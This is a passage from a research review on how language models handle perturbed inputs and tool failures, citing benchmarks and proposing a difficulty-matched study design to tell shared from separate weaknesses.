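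The model may have become better at recognising irrelevant text, or it may have become less responsive to any added text. Researchers can tell which by adding text that should change the answer, such as a correction to one of the numbers in a problem. A model that has learned to judge relevance will use the correction, while one that has only become less responsive will ignore it.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined the same question for models that use outside software. They divided 22 perturbations into four groups: noisy text, confusing choices of tool, misleading information about tools, and errors while a tool runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first three groups and tested it on all four. Compared with a model that had the same training on clean examples, it closed about 27% of the gap caused by running errors, even though its training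 included none, and about the same share of the gap caused by misleading information, which it had trained on.

The two models were about equally accurate on clean tasks (64.3% and 63.8%), so general improvement doesn't easily explain this transfer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more persistent. Their test has only one failure per task, on the first use of a tool, and gives full credit for trying again with the right tool. A model that always tried again would therefore do well even if it couldn't tell one error from another. Including tasks where trying again is wrong, for instance because a tool has permanently stopped working, would control for this.

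### Recovery from different tool failures

*BENCH2ROBUST* includes tasks of that kind. In some, a tool is permanently blocked and the model has to find another. In others, nothing works and the model should stop. The second kind appears only in training, because the underlying tests give no credit for stopping correctly.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to improve Qwen3-4B's recovery from failures. They gave it notes on which tools could replace others, when to try again, and the past recovery rate for each failure. They also trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for six of their nine kinds of failure.

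| Failure | Original model | With notes | With notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Unreadable response | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Rejected credentials | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Changed input format | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| False information | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The notes helped most with the first three failures and seemed to hurt when a tool returned false information. Training then added 10 to 13 points for each of the last three failures and only 1 to 6 for the others. The notes and training seem to address two different kinds of problem, but Chen and colleagues call this pattern "descriptive heterogeneity" and don't claim that the failures have different mechanisms.

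Their caution is justified. With both remedies, the model completed 34% to 41% of tasks for each of the nine kinds of failure, up from a range of 6% to 34%. If something else about the tasks prevents it from doing much better, training will add most where the notes left most room. The total gain was similar, at 23 to 29 points, for the six kinds of failure that produce a visible error. It is harder to explain this way why the notes lowered performance on tasks with false information, but the reason may be that most of their advice concerns errors that a model can see.

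Some of the benefit of training remained without the notes. On tasks the model had not trained on, it completed 26.4% when tools failed, up from 20.1%. Its score with working tools hardly changed, so general improvement is an unlikely explanation. But all the failures appeared together in training, so it is unclear whether training on timeouts alone would have helped with false information. Each result also comes from a single training run, and another run might have spread the gains differently.

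### Training on failures that a model has already made

Researchers can also collect a model's own mistakes and group them afterwards, instead of choosing subtypes in advance. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this for natural language inference in *Learning What to Fail On*. A language model writes new examples, and their system keeps an example if the target model gets it wrong and three other models agree that its label is correct. The system groups these failures by text similarity. A second program chooses which groups to train the target model on, and learns from how much each round of training improves the model.

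The accuracy of RoBERTa-base rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on one standard test and from 54.7% to 72.0% on another. These large gains are averages over whole tests, so they don't show whether training on one group of failures, such as those involving negation, improved every kind of question or only questions of the same kind. To find out, Kazoom and colleagues could train a separate copy of the model on each group and test it on new failures from all the groups.

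Even then, the groups might not match the causes of the failures. The system sorts failures by the content of the examples and their correct answers, so it could group two mistakes about football together even if one involves a negation and the other a number. Transfer within such a group could come from practice with the topic, and transfer between groups could occur because the system split one kind of mistake across several topics.

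## A study design that could decide

None of the tests described so far can decide by itself between shared difficulty and separate weaknesses. One study could combine them so that each makes up for what another misses:

1. Write 1,000 base questions. Give each one two kinds of typo, a paraphrase, a distractor and a false premise, all in mild, medium and heavy forms.
2. Give every version to a panel of about 200 models from many developers. Use their answers to measure how hard each version is, and choose versions that are equally hard.
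3. Choose eight training recipes, each with its own model design, training text and method. Train five models from each, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text. Keep these test models out of the panel.
4. Test them on half of the base questions and look for reversals between recipes.
5. Test any reversal again on the other half, with newly worded perturbations.
6. For reversals that survive, measure how often the two kinds of failure coincide, whether repairs transfer, and whether the same internal parts correct both.

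Using the same base questions for every subtype prevents differences in topic from being mistaken for differences between perturbations. Topic can matter a good deal. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) removed overly similar questions from benchmarks. Scores shifted on the medical benchmark PubMedQA but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

If one ability and a logistic curve explain the answers, two models' log-odds of a correct answer differ by the same amount on every item, because the item's difficulty cancels out. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on a similar cancellation to compare one model's answers to the same question in several languages, though it must assume translation leaves difficulty unchanged. Perturbations are likely to change difficulty, and nobody knows the true curve. If the subtypes are matched for difficulty, the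 models are compared on the same part of the curve, so the result depends less on its shape.

The repeated training runs show how much scores vary by chance from run to run. If scores on typos have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs of the same recipe, the difference between two recipes' five-run averages has a standard error of about 3.2 points, however many questions the models answer. Few organisations could afford to train a leading model five times. The study would probably have to use small models or repeat only the last stage of training, so its results might not hold for the largest models.

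### Measuring difficulty

Researchers usually estimate difficulty with the Rasch model, the logistic curve used earlier. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models answered which questions correctly. If panel models with an ability of 0 solve a question 73% of the time, its difficulty is −1. If they solve the misspelt version 50% of the time, that version has a difficulty of 0, so the typo raised the difficulty by 1.

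Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty this way for six datasets, using 4,354 to 5,870 models for each. They then tested newer models not used in the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest. Human measures of difficulty were a poor substitute. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

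The designer's labels for perturbation strength aren't enough either. In *ToolRobustBench*, average success fell from 86.9% under light perturbations to 49.1% under heavy ones, but some subtypes didn't follow this order. An obvious heavy failure could be easier to recognise than an ambiguous lighter one.

The study should estimate the panel models' abilities only from the unaltered questions. Otherwise, a panel model's trouble with typos would lower its estimated ability and distort the estimated difficulty of everything else. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) handled a similar problem by using the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to put all the languages on one scale. The unaltered questions can serve as anchors here.

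Researchers also need to check the answer key before matching items. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, found that about 1% of the grade-school problems they examined had a reference answer that conflicted with the correct solution. Those problems seemed 3.7 units harder than the rest. A typo item with a wrong reference answer could therefore be matched with a false-premise item that is truly hard.

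### Why one model cannot set the standard

Suppose models A and B are equally able, except that A has a weakness for typos equivalent to losing 1 unit of ability. If researchers choose items so that A scores 50% on both typos and distractors, the typo items will be 1 unit easier than the distractor items. B will then score 50% on distractors and 73% on typos, which hides A's weakness and makes B seem unusually good at reading misspelt text. If the researchers instead match the items' difficulty using a panel of models without this weakness, B can score 50% on both, while A scores 50% on distractors and 27% on typos.

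A related problem arises when researchers build harder tests by removing the questions that one model finds easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that this filtering can distort the ranking of other models and can be unfairly hard on models built from the same base as the filtering model. A panel drawn mostly from one family would have the same fault, so it should include only a few models from each family. A weakness that all models share equally will count as difficulty in the panel's results, but it can't cause reversals.

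Difficulty estimates are noisy, so some items will appear to match only by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the items with half the panel and checking the match with the other half.

### Equal averages with different spreads

Two subtypes can have the same average accuracy and still differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. In this example, every typo item has a difficulty of 0, while half the false-premise items are very easy (−3) and half are very hard (3).

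| Ability | Typos | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |

A panel with equal numbers of these models would average 50% on both subtypes. Yet the weakest model seems unusually bad at handling typos in particular, and the strongest unusually good. The gaps on false premises are also so small that chance could easily reverse them.

Matching items one at a time avoids this. For each base question, the researchers keep a typo version and a false-premise version whose difficulties differ by no more than, say, 0.3. They may have to pair a heavy typo with a mild false premise, and drop base questions that have no suitable pair. The two subtypes then have similar spreads of difficulty as well as similar averages.

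Even then, success might rise more steeply with ability on one subtype, so the researchers should compare how widely panel scores vary on each. Psychologists call a test's capacity to spread people out its *discriminating power*, as *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* explains. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* measured it by multiplying the variance of people's scores by the test's reliability, and got 33.4 for a verbal memory task and 49.2 for a spatial one. With only 24 people, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result is weak evidence that the tasks were equivalent. A panel of 200 models would give a much more precise comparison.

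A mismatch between tests can strengthen a finding. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* compared two tests of mental control in people with schizophrenia. The patients had a specific deficit on one test, even though its key trials had less than a fifth as much true variation between people as the other test's. A test with more true variation is more likely to show a false deficit, so the mismatch made the finding more convincing.

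### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for four possible causes of failure, each acting alone. "Shared failures" means that one model fails two versions of the same question more often than expected, given the panel's estimate of difficulty and how reliably the model answers the original.

| Explanation | Reversals | Shared failures | Transfer of repair | Patching across subtypes |
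|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | None beyond chance | None | Near 1 between all subtypes | The same parts correct every kind of failure |
| One ability plus a readiness to object | Only between false premises and other subtypes | Fewer than expected between typos and false premises | Near 1 between typos and distractors, negative from false premises to typos | The same parts correct typo and distractor failures, and making the model object more helps with false premises but harms the rest |
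| A general ability plus subtype-specific parts | Between any subtypes, mostly among models of similar ability | More between two kinds of typo than between typos and distractors | Between 0 and 1 | Some parts correct both kinds of failure and others only one |
| Separate mechanisms | Between any subtypes, in up to about half of all pairs of models | Between two kinds of typo, but not between typos and distractors | Near 0 | Each kind of failure has its own parts |

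Some results are much better than others at separating particular explanations.

| Explanations to separate | Most useful result |
|---|---|
| One ability, or one ability plus a readiness to object | Reversals that involve false premises and disappear once the researchers also count objections to sound questions |
| A readiness to object, or subtype-specific causes | Reversals between typos and distractors, where objecting is always wrong |
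| One ability, or separate mechanisms | All four columns |
| A general ability plus specific parts, or separate mechanisms | Transfer and patching |

Reversals don't help much with the last choice. The two explanations differ only in how many reversals they predict, and even separate mechanisms would produce few reversals if richer developers improved them all together. Repair and patching can still distinguish the explanations in that case, because they change one thing at a time within a model.

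In both tests, the training items need to be matched for difficulty too, and the comparison copy should train on equally difficult unaltered questions. Kordi and colleagues found that training on questions of one difficulty helped less as the test questions became easier or harder than that, and sometimes left a model worse than before. Training on easy typos could therefore fail to help with hard distractors even if both failures have the same cause.

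Patching is harder with false premises. Restoring internal values from the original question would make the model answer that question, when it should object to the false premise. The researchers should instead take the values from a differently worded false-premise question that the model handled correctly. To compare subtypes, they would find the parts of the model where restoring values corrects typo failures, then restore those same parts in distractor and false-premise failures of similar difficulty.

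### Searching for reversals without finding false ones

Eight recipes form 28 pairs, and five subtypes, counting the two kinds of typo separately, form 10 pairs, so a reversal could appear in 280 places. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) developed a test for a similar search in *LLM GerryMandering*, which asked whether language models treat people with two identities differently from what each identity would predict on its own. Many audits report an interaction whenever a combination fares worse than either identity alone, but the separate effects of the two identities can add up to the same result.

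The same mistake is easy to make with robustness scores. Suppose the overall average is 70%, model A averages 60%, and the average on false premises is 50%. Adding the two effects (−10 and −20 points) predicts that model A will score 40% on false premises. That score would be lower than either average, but it wouldn't show that model A has a special weakness there.

The method in *LLM GerryMandering* has four steps:

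1. Predict the result for each combination by adding the separate effects of all the identities.
2. Measure how far the actual average is from this prediction.
3. Make 2,000 artificial datasets without interactions. Each keeps the predictions but randomly flips the sign of what the prediction left unexplained for each person.
4. Adjust the distances for the size of each group, and record the largest one in each artificial dataset. A real combination counts as an interaction only if its distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

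Recording the largest distance accounts for the size of the search. Rahul and colleagues checked the method on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 combinations and no interactions. The usual criterion produced an average of 66.1 false interactions per dataset, and theirs produced 0.09. When they added interactions of known size, their method detected 84% of them, while the usual criterion detected 32%, even with the improved artificial datasets.

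These results are for continuous scores. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the scores to a rating scale, their method falsely detected an interaction in 20% of datasets, not the 5% they had designed it for. Rounding can itself create departures from simple addition. Marking answers as right or wrong is even coarser rounding, so a robustness study would need to adapt the method.

The study could fit the one-ability model to the real answers, then use it to simulate 2,000 sets of right and wrong answers. The simulations should include variation between training runs and each language model's quirks on particular questions, or they will underestimate how large a chance reversal can be. The researchers would measure each reversal by the smaller of its two gaps, in standard errors, because a reversal is only as convincing as its weaker gap. They would record the largest value in each simulation.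 To count as more than chance, a reversal in the real answers would have to exceed 95% of those maxima.

The interaction would then have to appear again on the 500 unused base questions. Only about half of the combinations that *LLM GerryMandering* flagged reappeared in a new sample, though that sample was half the size of the original and may have missed some real interactions. Rewording the prompts also weakened or removed one of the main effects in most models, so the second half of the robustness study should use new wordings.

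Rahul and colleagues also used a more sensitive test that changed only two labels in a description. In 12 of 13 models, it revealed an interaction between caste and class that their main search had too little data to detect. Writing typo and false-premise versions of the same base questions allows a similar comparison. For each question, researchers can take the gap between two models on the typo version and subtract their gap on the false-premise version.

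### Elements that existing studies supply

Several studies provide parts of this design. Hu and colleagues and Golsefid each applied all their perturbations to the same base questions. Golsefid's results also show why the subtypes need separate scores. When scores were averaged over the families, the four models kept the same order at the first four severity levels, but gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini swapped order between noise and padding. Kordi and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both provide the method for measuring difficulty, and McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 versions of BERT can serve as a template for repeated training.

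Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, came close to testing difficulty against type of perturbation. They altered one step of a model's written reasoning, rather than the question, and had the model continue from there. The figures below are the percentages of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Alteration | Grade-school problems | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
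| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a larger set of 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty, 0.8% to the type of alteration and 0.4% to the interaction between them. But the interaction in the table is large, because changed numbers do less harm than misleading statements on the easy problems and far more on the hard ones. Only about 1,550 of the continuations involved the hard arithmetic, so this contrast had little influence on the overall percentages. Jia and Mu also measured difficulty by the tested model's own accuracy, which they acknowledge mixes task difficulty with model competence. A study could avoid both problems by using equal numbers of continuations for each combination of difficulty and alteration, and by using a separate panel to measure difficulty.

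Hu and colleagues give a good example of confirming a result on new items. Restoring one internal component had no clear benefit across all their rewrites, so they changed their rule to focus on failures and set it before testing on 250 new questions. The restoration corrected 13 of 27 failures, while random edits corrected none in 108 attempts.

Joshi and He's tables are a good model for testing transfer of repair, though they didn't match their subtypes for difficulty. Patching across subtypes has the least earlier work to build on. In Gemma, Hu and colleagues found that the edits needed to undo two different kinds of rewrite pointed in partly similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.34 (1 is identical), compared with 0.47 for two rewrites of the same kind. Edits borrowed from other questions corrected failures in 5 of 96 attempts when they came from the same kind of rewrite,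 and in 5 of 96 when they came from a different kind. Even a question's own edit corrected only 3 of 24 failures, so the intervention was too weak to show whether the kinds of rewrite share a cause.
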